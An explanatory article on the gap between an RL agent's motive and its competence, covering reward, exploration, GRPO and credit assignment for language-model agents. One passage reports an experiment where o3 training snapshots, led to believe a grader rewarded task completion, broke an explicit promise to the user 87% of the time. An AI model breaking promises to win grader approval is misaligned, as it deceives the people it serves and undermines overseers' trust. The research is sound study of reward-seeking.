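# Why reinforcement-learning agents that aim at an outcome can fail to secure it

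## What it means for a trained agent to want an outcome

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical score, and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Nobody shows it the correct action, whereas an image classifier is trained on photographs that people have already labelled. Engineers have used the method to train game-playing programs and robots, and more recently to turn language models into agents that browse the web, write software and operate other tools. It is natural to say that such an agent wants whatever its training scored, but an agent can aim at an outcome and still not act in the way that secures it, a shortfall called the motive-competence gap.

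### Agents, policies and rewards

The learner is the agent, and everything outside it is the environment. At each step, the agent observes something of the environment's state and picks an action. The environment then changes and returns a reward, which is a single number. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions, now usually a neural network that gives each available action a probability. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task. Training alternates between collecting rollouts and adjusting the network to increase the expected total reward over a whole rollout. A chess program can therefore learn to give up its queen when doing so improves its chances of winning.

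AlphaZero, a program from the company DeepMind that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, is about as clean an example as exists. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave it the rules of each game and a score of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. For a board position the network produces a probability for each move, **p**, and an estimate *v* of how the game will end. A search procedure, guided by both, simulates continuations and returns improved move probabilities, **π**, from which the program picks its move. Once the game has ended with result *z*, training adjusts the network's parameters *θ* to reduce

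(*z* − *v*)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + *c*‖*θ*‖²

The first term shrinks as the predicted result approaches the real one, the second shrinks as the network's move preferences approach those of the search, and the last keeps the parameters small. No term represents material or king safety. Starting from random play, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, the reigning computer chess champion, after four hours of training.

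A language model starts out differently. It first learns to imitate text, and then usually to imitate demonstrations of good answers. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, contrast two ways of applying reinforcement learning after that. In the older one the model reads a prompt, writes one answer and receives one score, so the whole decision problem has a single step. In what they call agentic reinforcement learning, the model acts over many steps in an environment that it sees only in part. Some of its outputs are plain text. Others are actions, which call a search engine, say, or change something in the environment. The reward for taking action *a* in state *s* at step *t* is

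- *r*_task when the agent completes the task,
- *r*_sub(*s*, *a*) for progress on a single step, if the designers choose to pay for that,
- 0 otherwise,

and training tries to raise the expected value of Σ *γ*ᵗ*R*(*s*, *a*), the sum of these rewards over the rollout. The discount factor *γ*, a number between 0 and 1, makes later reward count for less. Designers often leave out the payment for single steps. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026), which proposes a denser kind of reward, describes the typical practice as paying for a correct final answer or a completed task, an arrangement that gives every step along the way identical credit.

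A toy task can have the same structure. An agent has to fetch a key and carry it to a locked door, with the goal on the other side. The route takes eight moves. At each move the agent has four options, one right and three wrong, and a wrong move ends the attempt. The agent receives a reward of 1 at the goal and nothing for earlier steps, such as picking up the key or reaching the door with it. Only one of the 4⁸ = 65,536 possible eight-move sequences leads to the reward. The task's horizon, meaning the number of dependent steps between its start and its result, is eight.

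### Three things that go by the name of motivation

People who say the key-and-door agent wants "the goal" may mean any of three things, which do not always coincide.

People who say an agent wants an outcome may mean that it wants the reward, the number its designers attached to reaching the goal. Textbooks describe the agent's objective as maximising reward. This is a fair description of training, but it may or may not be true of the trained network. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that a model can reliably earn high reward without reasoning about reward or even representing it internally. For example, a key-and-door agent that succeeds every time may have learned only eight good habits.

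When people say that an agent wants an outcome, they may also mean its stated aim, the goal that somebody has put into words. Often a user states the aim in a prompt, but the model can also state one itself, in its answer or in the reasoning it writes before it acts. In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Noam Kolt (2025) imagines a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months. Kolt asks what such an instruction authorises, including whether any platform will do and how often the agent should check back with the user. More basically, the instruction may not govern what the agent does, let alone give it the knowledge to make a million dollars.

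The third thing is the motive, the aim that actually steers the agent's choices. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, define motivation without requiring anything like human desire. They treat a network's decisions as the joint product of many "cognitive patterns", computations inside the network that influence its actions. A motivation towards X is a pattern that favors the actions it believes will lead to X. X can be long-term power or just a closing bracket after every opening one, so an agent can have motivations in this sense without having any coherent long-term goal. They also stress that this is a model of inputs and outputs, useful for prediction, and does not assume that any part of the network is structured like a motive or a belief. On this account, saying that the agent wants to get through the door roughly means that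 its choices would change if its beliefs about how to get through the door changed.

Højmark and colleagues, who work at the safety organisation Apollo Research and at OpenAI, ran an experiment to distinguish a model that aims for the approval of its grader (the automated process that scores its outputs) from one that aims for what its developers intend. The two behave identically as long as the grader approves of what the developers intend, so the researchers fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents in which the two conflict. One copy's documents implied that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other's implied the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

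The models were snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. A late snapshot broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early snapshot, the rates were 40% and 24%. The difference within each pair is more informative than any single rate, because all the documents discuss honesty and seem to have made the early snapshot more honest whichever behavior they said was rewarded. The 78-point gap between two copies of the late snapshot that differ only in what they believe about the grader and the leadership is good evidence of a motive that no one would have predicted from the promise or the developers' intentions.

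A follow-up post, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, explains that the motive behind good behaviour matters in practice because two models with different motives can behave almost identically in training and then produce radically different results in deployment.

### Wanting it and being able to do it

Competence is the knowledge and skill that an outcome requires. It varies separately from motive, so neighbours looking after someone's houseplants could have any of four combinations of the two. A neighbour who cares about the plants and knows about plants will water each one when it needs it, and they will live. A neighbour who cares just as much but knows nothing about plants will water the cactus every day until its roots rot. A professional gardener who agreed out of politeness and doesn't care about the plants may let them all dry out. A teenager who neither cares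 nor knows about plants will probably forget them.

The owner comes home to dead plants in three of the four cases and can't tell from the plants which case it was. Living plants aren't conclusive either, since the forgetful teenager might well keep a cactus alive because it does fine with neglect. An agent with no motive to produce this outcome may still have a motive to produce another. The gardener, for example, may be skilfully taking cuttings to sell. The gardener would then be succeeding at the wrong aim, unlike the devoted neighbour, who had the right aim but failed to achieve it.

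The alignment researcher Jan Leike makes a similar distinction for AI systems in *What is the alignment problem?* In Leike's terms, a system is capable if it could do the intended task, and aligned if it does the task as well as it could. Whenever a system doesn't do what its user intended, it has a capability problem, an alignment problem or both. Leike's example is a customer-service representative who won't answer a question. The representative may not know the answer, or the employer may have forbidden giving it, and the caller has little chance of finding out which. Showing that a system is misaligned requires showing that it could have done the task, which is generally very hard to prove when the system doesn't do it.

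Leike's definition of alignment problems covers more than missing motives, though. An agent might pursue the goal, work out the right move and then make a different one. In one sense of "could", it could have done the task, so Leike's definition would count the failure as misalignment even though the agent had the right aim. Under a rival definition, which considers only whether a system is trying to do what its operator wants, the same failure would be one of competence. A reader of Leike's post raised a similar question, asking what it means for a system to be capable of the right thing and decide against it. Another objected to the everyday examples, which include unwanted promotional emails and the advert before a music video. Those systems serve somebody well, but not the person who gets the email or sees the advert.

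### A weak player still aims to win

In *Focus*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Adam Shimi (2020) argues that a system can do badly at a goal and still count as aiming at it. Shimi accepts the common view, which goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, that a system has a goal if treating it as having one yields accurate and efficient predictions of its behaviour. But Shimi rejects the assumption, which people often add, that the behaviour to predict is success. For example, AlphaGo, a Go program DeepMind built before AlphaZero, makes good sense as a player that aims to win, but it would consistently lose to AlphaZero, which is stronger. If aiming to win meant winning, AlphaGo would stop aiming to win when it faced AlphaZero, even though nothing inside it had changed.

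The match is a thought experiment, but published results come close to it. Silver and colleagues report that after eight hours of training, AlphaZero passed the rating of AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat the professional Lee Sedol. The fully trained program then played 100 games against AlphaGo Zero, an intermediate program trained for three days, and won 60 of them. Those 60 losses give little reason to think AlphaGo Zero wasn't trying to win. Shimi does allow that somebody can play so badly that it becomes debatable whether they are trying to win at all.

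To measure trying separately from winning, Shimi proposed a quantity called focus. Describe the system *S* as a rule from situations to actions, and the goal *G* as a set of states. Define a reward worth 1 in every state that belongs to *G* and 0 in every other state. Collect all the policies that reinforcement learning could produce from that reward, including the half-trained ones from the middle of a run, and call the collection Pol(*G*). Pick a measure *d* of the distance between two policies, such as the number of situations in which they act differently. Then

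focus(*S*, *G*) ∝ 1 / *d*(*S*, Pol(*G*))

A system's focus on a goal is higher the closer the system is to one that training on that goal could have produced. Even a clumsy player can have high focus, because training produces clumsy players before it produces good ones.

Shimi acknowledged problems with this definition. If a run with no training counts, every policy can be its own starting point, so every system has perfect focus on every goal. Shimi tentatively proposed requiring enough training to update the value of every state at least once. Some such requirement is necessary because, in the key-and-door task, a run that never reaches the goal receives only zero rewards and may return the random policy it began with, which would then count as perfectly focused on the door. Trivial goals are also a problem. Every system has maximal focus on a goal that contains every possible state, so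 Shimi wanted to discount goals by how trivial they are. One commenter, Michele Campolo, added the case of a long chain of states in which one agent's goal is a certain state and another agent's goal is the state right after it. Although the goals are distinct, the share of states in which the two agents act differently shrinks as the chain gets longer.

Rohin Shah, summarising the post for the Alignment Newsletter, agreed that a system need not be fully competent to be goal-directed, but had a reservation about the construction. Shah sees generalisation, the ability to carry a goal over into unfamiliar situations, as a key feature of goal-directedness, and the policies that reinforcement learning then produced were terrible at it. SARSA, a simple algorithm that Shimi had suggested as a test bed, does not generalise at all in its tabular form, because it stores a separate value for each state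 and what it learns about one does not affect the others. Letting the algorithm train until it has seen everything creates the opposite problem. Suppose somebody who wants to eat sweet things tries an unfamiliar fruit and finds it bitter. The policies in Pol(*G*) would already avoid that fruit because of their training, so the measure would rate this person as less goal-directed for lacking information they had no way of getting beforehand.

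Shimi agreed with the example. The only defence was that focus might stay high if such experiments were rare, and Shimi later wondered whether the measure should be based on reinforcement learning at all. Shah's objection about poor generalisation has probably weakened since 2020, because agents built on language models now transfer a good deal of what they learn between tasks. The bitter fruit example is still as much of a problem, because any measure built from well-informed policies will rate an uninformed agent as if it were indifferent to the outcome.

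A commenter called xuan suggested a further distinction between competence and effort. An agent that is very good at searching for a plan but spends little computation on it could get the same result as one that searches badly for a long time, though only the first is holding back. With these distinctions made, goal-directedness is the extent to which an agent uses whatever abilities it has to pursue a given goal.

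### Where an agent that is after the goal can fail

Suppose that the key-and-door agent has the right motive, so that it chooses whatever moves it believes lead to the goal. It can still fail in several ways. It may never reach the goal in training, and so have no reward to learn from. When an attempt goes wrong at the seventh move, training based only on the result may treat the six good moves before it as mistakes. If learning is slow, the designers may start rewarding the agent for getting the key, and it may then come to pursue the key instead of the door. Training may also strengthen the agent's motive to reach the door without teaching it how to get there. The agent may work out the right fifth move and then make a different one. Even a policy that is nearly always right has eight chances to make a mistake, or eighty on a longer route.

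These failures resemble Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target, because training pushes hard on a number without producing the outcome the number stands for. The law fits the case of the key well, but it doesn't fit an agent that is trying to reach the door and turns the wrong way at the sixth move, because that agent has the right target and fails to reach it.

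## How reward becomes skill: exploration and credit assignment

The key-and-door agent has to reach the goal at least once before it can learn from the reward there. That takes exploration, which means trying actions whose results are not yet known. After a success, training should strengthen only the actions that caused it, and determining which ones did is called credit assignment. Either exploration or credit assignment can fail even when the reward is exactly what the designers intended.

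### Rewards that random play never finds

An untrained agent picks its moves at random and completes the route once in 65,536 attempts on average. It needs about 45,000 attempts for an even chance of at least one success. Every attempt before the first success earns zero reward, so the agent learns no more from failing at the last move than from failing at the first. Researchers call such a reward sparse. Doubling the route to sixteen moves raises the average to 4.3 billion attempts per success.

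The agent reaches the goal far sooner if it can recognise that it has got somewhere new and can find its way back. If it returns on each attempt to the furthest place it has reached and tries one new move from there, it needs four tries per move on average and reaches the goal after about 32 attempts.

The Atari game Montezuma's Revenge became the standard test of this problem. Its first room is a harder version of the key-and-door task. The player has to climb ladders, dodge a creature, pick up a key and go back to open one of two doors. DeepMind's deep Q-network, or DQN, had learned to play many other Atari games from the screen image, exploring by occasionally replacing its preferred action with a random one. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that DQN scored 0 in Montezuma's Revenge after 200 million frames.

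One remedy was to reward the agent for novelty. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) added a bonus for screens the agent had rarely seen. Counting visits doesn't work when almost every screen differs a little from every other, so the method estimated how familiar each screen was and converted that into a "pseudo-count". After 50 million frames, the agent with the bonus had seen 15 of the first level's 24 rooms, while the agent without it had seen two. The agent with the bonus had an average score of 2,461 by then and 3,439 after 100 million frames. A novelty bonus can also lead an agent away from a reward it has already found. The agent in *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* once collected a reward in a dead end and kept getting stuck there for a few episodes, until the bonus led it the other way.

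*Go-Explore* (2019) used the approach with which the key-and-door agent needs 32 attempts. The program keeps an archive of places it has reached, restores the game to one of them and explores from there, so it doesn't have to survive the whole route each time. Once it has found a sequence of actions that scores well, a further phase trains a network to imitate that sequence under random disturbances, because a memorised sequence would fail as soon as the game unfolded differently. The average score was 43,763, or 666,474 when the researchers supplied some knowledge of the game. The best score was 18,003,200, compared with a human world record of 1.2 million.

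A robot can't return to an earlier state by loading a saved game. *First return, then explore* (2020) describes a later version of Go-Explore that trained a policy to get back to promising places by playing. Since Montezuma's Revenge doesn't penalise losing a life, the policy learned to sacrifice lives to get past hazards or return to a room's entrance faster. It often reached the treasure room on its last life, and a bug in the emulator then stopped it from moving on to the next level, so the researchers had to end each attempt at the first death.

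### Groups in which every attempt fails

Thanks to its earlier training on text, a language model doesn't start from random play. On a hard enough task, though, it can be in nearly the same position as DQN. The usual training method makes this easy to calculate. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, the model attempts each problem several times, and the advantage of attempt *i* is its reward compared with the rest of the group:

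*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean(*r*)) / std(*r*)

Training makes the actions in an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If every attempt fails, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero and the network doesn't change. The same happens if every attempt succeeds. (In practice a small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero, and some versions leave out the division altogether.)

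Suppose a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts and is trained on groups of 16 rollouts. The chance that a group contains a success is 1 − 0.999¹⁶, or about 1.6%. The other 98.4% of groups take just as much compute to generate and provide no learning signal. At this group size, most groups contain no success whenever the success rate is below about 4%.

The measured share of groups that give no signal is also high. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) found that 85% of groups gave no signal at the worst point of one training run. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) found the same for 69% of 800 groups, each made up of four attempts at a primary-school maths problem. The average success rate understates how often this happens, because some problems are harder than others. If a model always solves half of its problems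 and never solves the rest, its success rate is 50% and it learns from none of them.

Existing remedies address different parts of the problem. *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes a method called DAPO that detects uninformative groups and replaces them with new samples. This keeps training updates informative but does little for a problem that the model never solves. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* studied scoring attempts against a fixed reference, so that even a group made up entirely of failures makes those failures less likely. With groups of four, its simplest variant reached 73.8% accuracy, compared with 28.4% for a standard method. With groups of eight, the gap narrowed to 85.8% versus 81.7%. Making failures less likely helps when there are few ways to fail, but the key-and-door task has 65,535 wrong sequences, and the agent would have to learn to avoid them more or less one by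 one.

A more direct approach, if a solution is already available, is to start the model partway through it. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) used this approach on a set of hard problems, only about 35% of which ordinary GRPO solved in 16 attempts. It gave the model enough of the beginning of a reference solution to bring the success rate to a chosen level, which made many of the unsolved problems learnable. Similarly, random play that starts six moves into the key-and-door route would succeed once in 16 attempts.

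In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) studied how many successes training needs, using a small world of locked chests. Two tools, such as a key and a hammer, lie beside each obstacle. The key normally opens the chest 80% of the time, but in some games the lock has changed and only the hammer works. If that happens in 5% of games, two failures with the key raise the probability of a changed lock to 57%, and the hammer becomes the better choice. The researchers trained small language models from scratch on 9 million games played by a scripted player, so they could control how often a model's training data included a switch to the hammer in time.

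When the switch appeared in 1 in 23 such decisions in the games, 9 of 10 reinforcement-learning runs with small groups learned it. When it appeared in at most 1 in 232, none of 90 runs did. Training made the models in those 90 runs worse, because choosing the key was still rewarded most of the time. Training therefore strengthened that choice and cut the models' small probability of choosing the hammer by a quarter to a half.

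The expected number of groups with at least one winning switch, which the researchers could compute before training, was a good predictor of whether a run would learn to switch. With about 35 such groups expected, a run had an even chance of learning. With 10, the chance was one in ten, and with 80 it was nine in ten. Extra successes within a group added little, so dividing the same 102,400 attempts into groups of 256 instead of 4 cut the share of successful runs from nine in ten to one in ten. With four to eight times the budget, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch that no earlier run had learned.

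The figure of 35 comes from that world and that training recipe, with models of at most 85 million parameters. If it also held for the problem that a model solves once in a thousand attempts, the model would need about 2,200 groups, or 35,000 rollouts, for even odds of learning it. The more general finding is that the number of successful groups predicted learning better than the number of attempts or problems under all twelve changes that the researchers made to the recipe. A model that seems unable to discover a solution may therefore only need more attempts.

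### Selecting strategies or creating them

Reinforcement learning might never produce a new strategy if it can strengthen only what a model already does occasionally. Researchers have debated this since *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared trained models with their base models. Such comparisons usually use pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. Training made the models more likely to solve a problem in one attempt, but the base models could already produce the reasoning in the trained models' answers. The range of problems that a model could solve with many attempts often narrowed as training continued. Training a model to imitate a stronger model's answers did introduce new ways of reasoning.

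Later experiments support this in some settings. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) identified 29 maths problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong before training and right afterwards. Given 64 attempts at each problem, the untrained model solved all 29. *Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models* (2026) used problems in which a familiar formula stops applying because physical conditions have changed. For seven of the eight types of change, none of roughly 8,500 samples earned a reward, and neither a different reward nor more training raised performance above the base model's limit.

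In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) studied selection using an invented arithmetic in which eleven numbers had scrambled names, so that a model couldn't rely on remembered sums. In some problems, the model had to find the result of several operations on a starting number. In others, it had to find the starting number from the result. The researchers taught one copy of a model to reason forward from the start, one to reason backward from the end, and one to use either method at random. All three solved about 80% of short problems. After reinforcement learning on longer ones, the forward-only copy levelled off at about 60% and the backward-only copy at about 50%, but the copy that knew both methods reached at least 95%, because it had learned which method suited which problem. Existing methods improved with practice on harder problems, but the researchers saw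 no new method appear.

The best evidence for the other side comes from Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. Their model learned to rewrite strings of letters by fixed rules, for example replacing "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a". It had to reduce a long string to a single letter, with a limit on how much it could write. Applying one rule at a time exceeded this limit on harder problems, so the model had to merge steps, such as by going straight from "bae" to "a". The original training data contained no merged steps. At the two highest levels of difficulty, the model solved none of 32 test problems in 1,024 attempts each before reinforcement learning, but afterwards it could solve problems at those levels within 16 attempts.

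This is consistent with the arithmetic of all-failing groups, because 60% of the training problems were still short enough to solve one rule at a time, and those problems supplied the early rewards. Single-rule steps were more common at first, and merged steps became more common only after about 12,500 training iterations. The model learned to merge steps only if the data it had seen beforehand showed reductions one after another. The same number of isolated reductions was not enough.

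Abdulsalam and colleagues then repeated the test with Qwen3-4B, an ordinary pretrained language model, on simplifying logic circuits. At four levels of difficulty beyond the writing limit, the trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 circuits within 16 attempts. Before reinforcement learning, it had rarely solved any within 1,024 attempts. The trained model also correctly applied one kind of merged step that training had never shown or required, on 7 of the 9 circuits where that step came up.

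The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Krishnamurthy and colleagues rewarded a choice between two complete methods, and their model learned to choose. Abdulsalam and colleagues set problems that no available method could solve within the limit, and their model built one from parts it already had. The review *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) takes a similar position. It holds that training mostly selects among existing behaviours where the base model already succeeds, but may produce new behaviour near the edge of what the model can do. Training duration also matters, since in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* 2,000 further steps after an apparent plateau raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%.

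*Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) found that reinforcement learning largely preserved the low-level skills of agents that work in a computer's command line, but changed how they combined those skills. Two models that performed about equally after imitation training performed very differently after reinforcement learning, and the better one had practised a wider range of basic skills. An agent that can already pick up keys and unlock doors may therefore learn from reward to do one after the other. An agent that never picks up a key can't reach the goal, so it gets no reward to learn from.

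### One score for every step

Once a rollout has succeeded, training has to turn a single number into changes to many actions. Most methods do this with a policy gradient. For a rollout *τ* of *H* steps with total reward *r*(*τ*), *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) writes the basic estimator as

*ĝ*(*τ*) = *r*(*τ*) Σₜ ∇_θ log π_θ(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ), summed from *t* = 1 to *H*

The term ∇_θ log π_θ(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ) is the direction to adjust the network's parameters *θ* to make action *a*ₜ more likely in state *s*ₜ. The formula adds up these directions for all the actions in the rollout and multiplies the sum by the reward. Averaged over enough rollouts, the result is the correct direction for increasing expected reward, but the result from any one rollout can point in a very different direction.

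The error grows with the horizon *H* because every action adds a term to the estimate, even if the action made no difference. The terms from irrelevant actions cancel out over many rollouts, but they add noise to each one. If the reward lies between 0 and 1 and the average squared size of each term is at most *C*, the variance of the estimate can grow in proportion to the number of steps, up to a bound of *CH*. If the agent instead collects a reward at every step, the total reward can also grow with *H*, and the standard bound rises to the order of *H*³.

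These are upper limits, and the useful part of the gradient may grow too, as it did in the paper's own control tasks. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (2023) isolates the effect in a case where each action affects only its immediate reward. Counting later rewards then adds no relevant information, so a longer horizon only adds noise to the advantage estimates.

An old improvement is to stop crediting an action for rewards that came before it. *Sample Efficient Policy Gradient Methods with Recursive Variance Reduction* (2019) notes that, in the discounted setting it considers, the variance then no longer depends on the horizon. The change doesn't help the key-and-door agent, whose only reward comes after all its actions.

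Suppose an agent makes four attempts and one succeeds. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. GRPO gives the success an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73 and each failure −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. It applies the same advantage to every step in an attempt, whether or not that step helped.

If the room also had a bell that did nothing, and the agent rang it during the successful attempt, ringing it would get +1.73, exactly as much as picking up the key. In one of the failed attempts, the agent made seven right moves and went wrong only at the eighth, yet all eight moves get −0.58. The successful attempt contains the same seven right moves, so each of them still gains 1.73 − 0.58 = +1.15 from these two attempts. But if the agent also rang the bell in that failed attempt and in neither of the other two failures, ringing it would gain +1.15 as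 well, and this group of results would not distinguish it from the seventh move.

Abdulsalam and colleagues derive the general rule. If *n* of the *G* attempts succeed, and some feature appears in *k*⁺ of the successes and *k*⁻ of the failures, then GRPO strengthens that feature in proportion to

*k*⁺/*n* − *k*⁻/(*G* − *n*)

This is the feature's frequency among successes minus its frequency among failures. It is 1 − 1/3 for both the bell and the seventh move, and zero for a first move that all four attempts got right. Over many groups, the bell's gains and losses cancel because ringing it doesn't affect success. The seventh move's don't cancel, because it does. The method eventually learns the difference, but it needs many rollouts to learn what a person would see by watching one.

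Comparing successes with failures is still better than copying successes whole. Abdulsalam and colleagues also tried rejection fine-tuning, which discards failed attempts and trains the model to imitate the rest. It improved faster than reinforcement learning at first and then levelled off. It also accumulated many more invalid rewrites, because the model imitated any mistakes in the attempts that happened to succeed.

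### Estimating what each step was worth

Better credit requires some estimate of how things stood before and after each action. A value function, *V*(*s*), supplies one by predicting the total reward that the agent will collect from state *s* onwards. AlphaZero's estimate of how a chess game will end is a value function. With *V* in hand, training can score an action by the change it brought about, known as the temporal-difference error:

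*δ*ₜ = *r*ₜ + *γV*(*s*ₜ₊₁) − *V*(*s*ₜ)

Suppose a half-trained key-and-door agent makes the right move 80% of the time. Its chance of reaching the goal is 0.8⁸ ≈ 0.17 at the start, 0.64 after six right moves and 0.80 after seven. With the discount *γ* set to 1, the first move in the attempt that failed at the last move now gets +0.04, and the credit rises with each right move to +0.16 for the seventh. The eighth move gets −0.80 because it turned a likely success into a failure. Ringing the bell gets zero because it doesn't change the chance of success.

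The agent has to learn these values too. Temporal-difference learning does this by moving *V*(*s*) a little towards *r* + *γV*(*s*′), where *s*′ is the next state. Because it uses one estimate to improve another, the agent can learn about a state before the rollout ends. However, the effect of a reward spreads slowly to earlier states. If the agent updates each state once as it passes through, its first success raises only the value of the last position before the goal. The next success raises the value of the position before that, and the value of the starting position rises only on the eighth success.

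Engineers often blend the value function's estimate with the actual result of the rollout, which passes reward information back to earlier steps immediately but is noisier. A wrong value function misplaces credit systematically, and averaging over more rollouts doesn't remove the error. With language models, the value network may also need to be as large as the model itself, which is a practical difficulty. GRPO became popular partly because it doesn't use one.

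Return redistribution avoids the slow journey backwards. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, explains the 2019 method RUDDER, which trains a network to predict the final reward from the part of a rollout seen so far. The credit for a step is the change in that prediction:

*c*ₜ = *R̂*(*s*₀:ₜ) − *R̂*(*s*₀:ₜ₋₁)

If rollouts in which the agent picks up the key succeed much more often, the network's predicted return jumps at that step, and the step gets the credit immediately. This method derives the size of each reward from outcomes, whereas in reward shaping designers decide by hand which steps to reward. But a network trained only on failures will predict zero everywhere, so there will be nothing to redistribute.

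Hindsight credit assignment starts from the result and looks back. It compares the probability that the agent took action *a* given that the rollout succeeded, *h*(*a* | *s*, success), with the probability that the policy gave that action beforehand:

*ρ* = *h*(*a* | *s*, success) / π(*a* | *s*)

The agent makes the right seventh move in every successful key-and-door attempt, so *h* is 1. The policy makes that move 80% of the time, so *ρ* = 1 / 0.8 = 1.25. The agent is equally likely to ring the bell at a given point whether or not the attempt succeeds, so the bell's ratio is 1. An action gets extra credit if its ratio is above 1 and less credit if it is below 1.

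### Credit assignment for language-model agents

Zhang collected 69 papers on credit assignment for language models from between January 2024 and July 2026, 56 of which propose core methods. Researchers are interested in the problem because the tasks are long. A maths answer runs from a few hundred tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) to 30,000 or more. In one reported setup for fixing software, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task, and credit for every action had to come from a single outcome. If a wrong tool call on turn 3 makes the attempt fail, dozens of sensible actions after it receive the same penalty as the mistake.

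Zhang estimates that the signal-to-noise ratio per action is roughly 100 times worse with 100 turns than with one. According to the survey, no single multiplier fits every case, because the noise depends on the baseline and on how the terms for different actions correlate. The figure is therefore best read as an order of magnitude.

Besides length, another obstacle to credit assignment is that some steps are hard to check or retry. In a maths derivation, one can check a step, or return to it and sample several continuations. A web agent often can't return to an earlier state of a website, and whether a search query was a good idea may depend on what the search returns. Zhang separates three reasons why an action might look bad afterwards: the agent chose badly with adequate information, it lacked information it had no way of getting, or it was right to gather information that turned out to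 be discouraging. Most methods judge the action by the outcome in all three cases.

Researchers may not be able to tell from logs alone whether an action helped or hurt. In Zhang's example, a hidden coin flip determines which of two actions the agent takes, and every recorded rollout succeeds. The records would be the same whether the first action raises the average reward by a half or lowers it by a half. To find out which is true, researchers would have to restore the situation and try the other action, or make assumptions that they can't confirm from the text of the log.

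The 2026 methods nevertheless achieve large gains by making better guesses about which actions deserve credit. In *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) use the language model as its own critic. After a rollout, they add the successful outcome to the prompt and measure the probability the model now assigns to each of the agent's actions, relative to the average action in that rollout. They add this score to the usual group advantage. With a 7-billion-parameter model, success on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, rose from 77.6% under GRPO to 91.4%, and to 96.9% when they also spread credit over neighbouring steps. On WebShop, where an agent must find and buy a product, success rose from 66.1% to 73.8%.

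This method requires an extra pass through the model, and its scores reflect what the model rates as plausible in hindsight, which may not be what caused the success. Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026) showed in *GraphHCA* that the extra pass is unnecessary when each action leads to exactly one next state and the chance of success depends only on the current state. The hindsight ratio then equals the probability of success after the action divided by the probability before it. For the seventh key-and-door move, this gives 0.80 / 0.64 = 1.25, the same as the earlier value.

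Zhu and colleagues merge identical states from all the rollouts in a group into one graph and use it to estimate the success probabilities. Failed rollouts also contribute if they pass through states from which others succeeded. The method beat GRPO by up to 24.6 percentage points on ALFWorld and the best competing step-level method by up to 4.7. In their tests, credit assignment took about 10 seconds with Tan and colleagues' approach, the slowest method they compared.

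*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) helps check how much of such gains comes from credit assignment. Its method combines one score for the whole rollout with separate scores for each step, and gives the step scores more weight where the model's response was more surprising. With this method, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 96.9% on ALFWorld, compared with 72.8% for GRPO. The extra computation took 0.09 seconds of a training iteration of about 372 seconds.

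But the GRPO figure came from another paper. When the researchers used only whole-rollout credit in their own setup, they got 85.9%, so more than half of the 24-point gap must come from other differences in training and evaluation, such as longer training and picking the best checkpoint. The remaining 11 points are better evidence for the method. A control also supports it, since success fell to 88.5% when the researchers shuffled each rollout's mixing weights among its steps.

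*Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) addresses longer searches. Its agent periodically summarises its work to save space and cites the earlier turns that supplied important evidence. In successful rollouts, cited turns get extra credit. A model could exploit this by citing everything, so the method compares citations across the group of rollouts. A turn cited in both successful and failed rollouts loses its bonus, and one cited repeatedly only in failed rollouts can get a larger penalty. On BrowseComp-Plus, a test of questions that require many searches, the method beat the strongest alternatives by 8.5 points with an 8-billion-parameter model and 5.6 points with a 32-billion-parameter one. The test set has only 83 questions, so 8.5 points is about seven questions. Comparing rollouts needs no additional model calls, though the agent must write the summaries and citations.

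Better credit assignment doesn't remove the need for exploration. If no rollout in a group reaches the goal, Zhu and colleagues' graph assigns every state a success probability of zero, and no action looks better than any other. In *Hindsight Credit Assignment over Trees for Agentic RL*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to address both problems by branching rollouts into trees and comparing results with past performance on related tasks, so that the agent learns more from a rare success.

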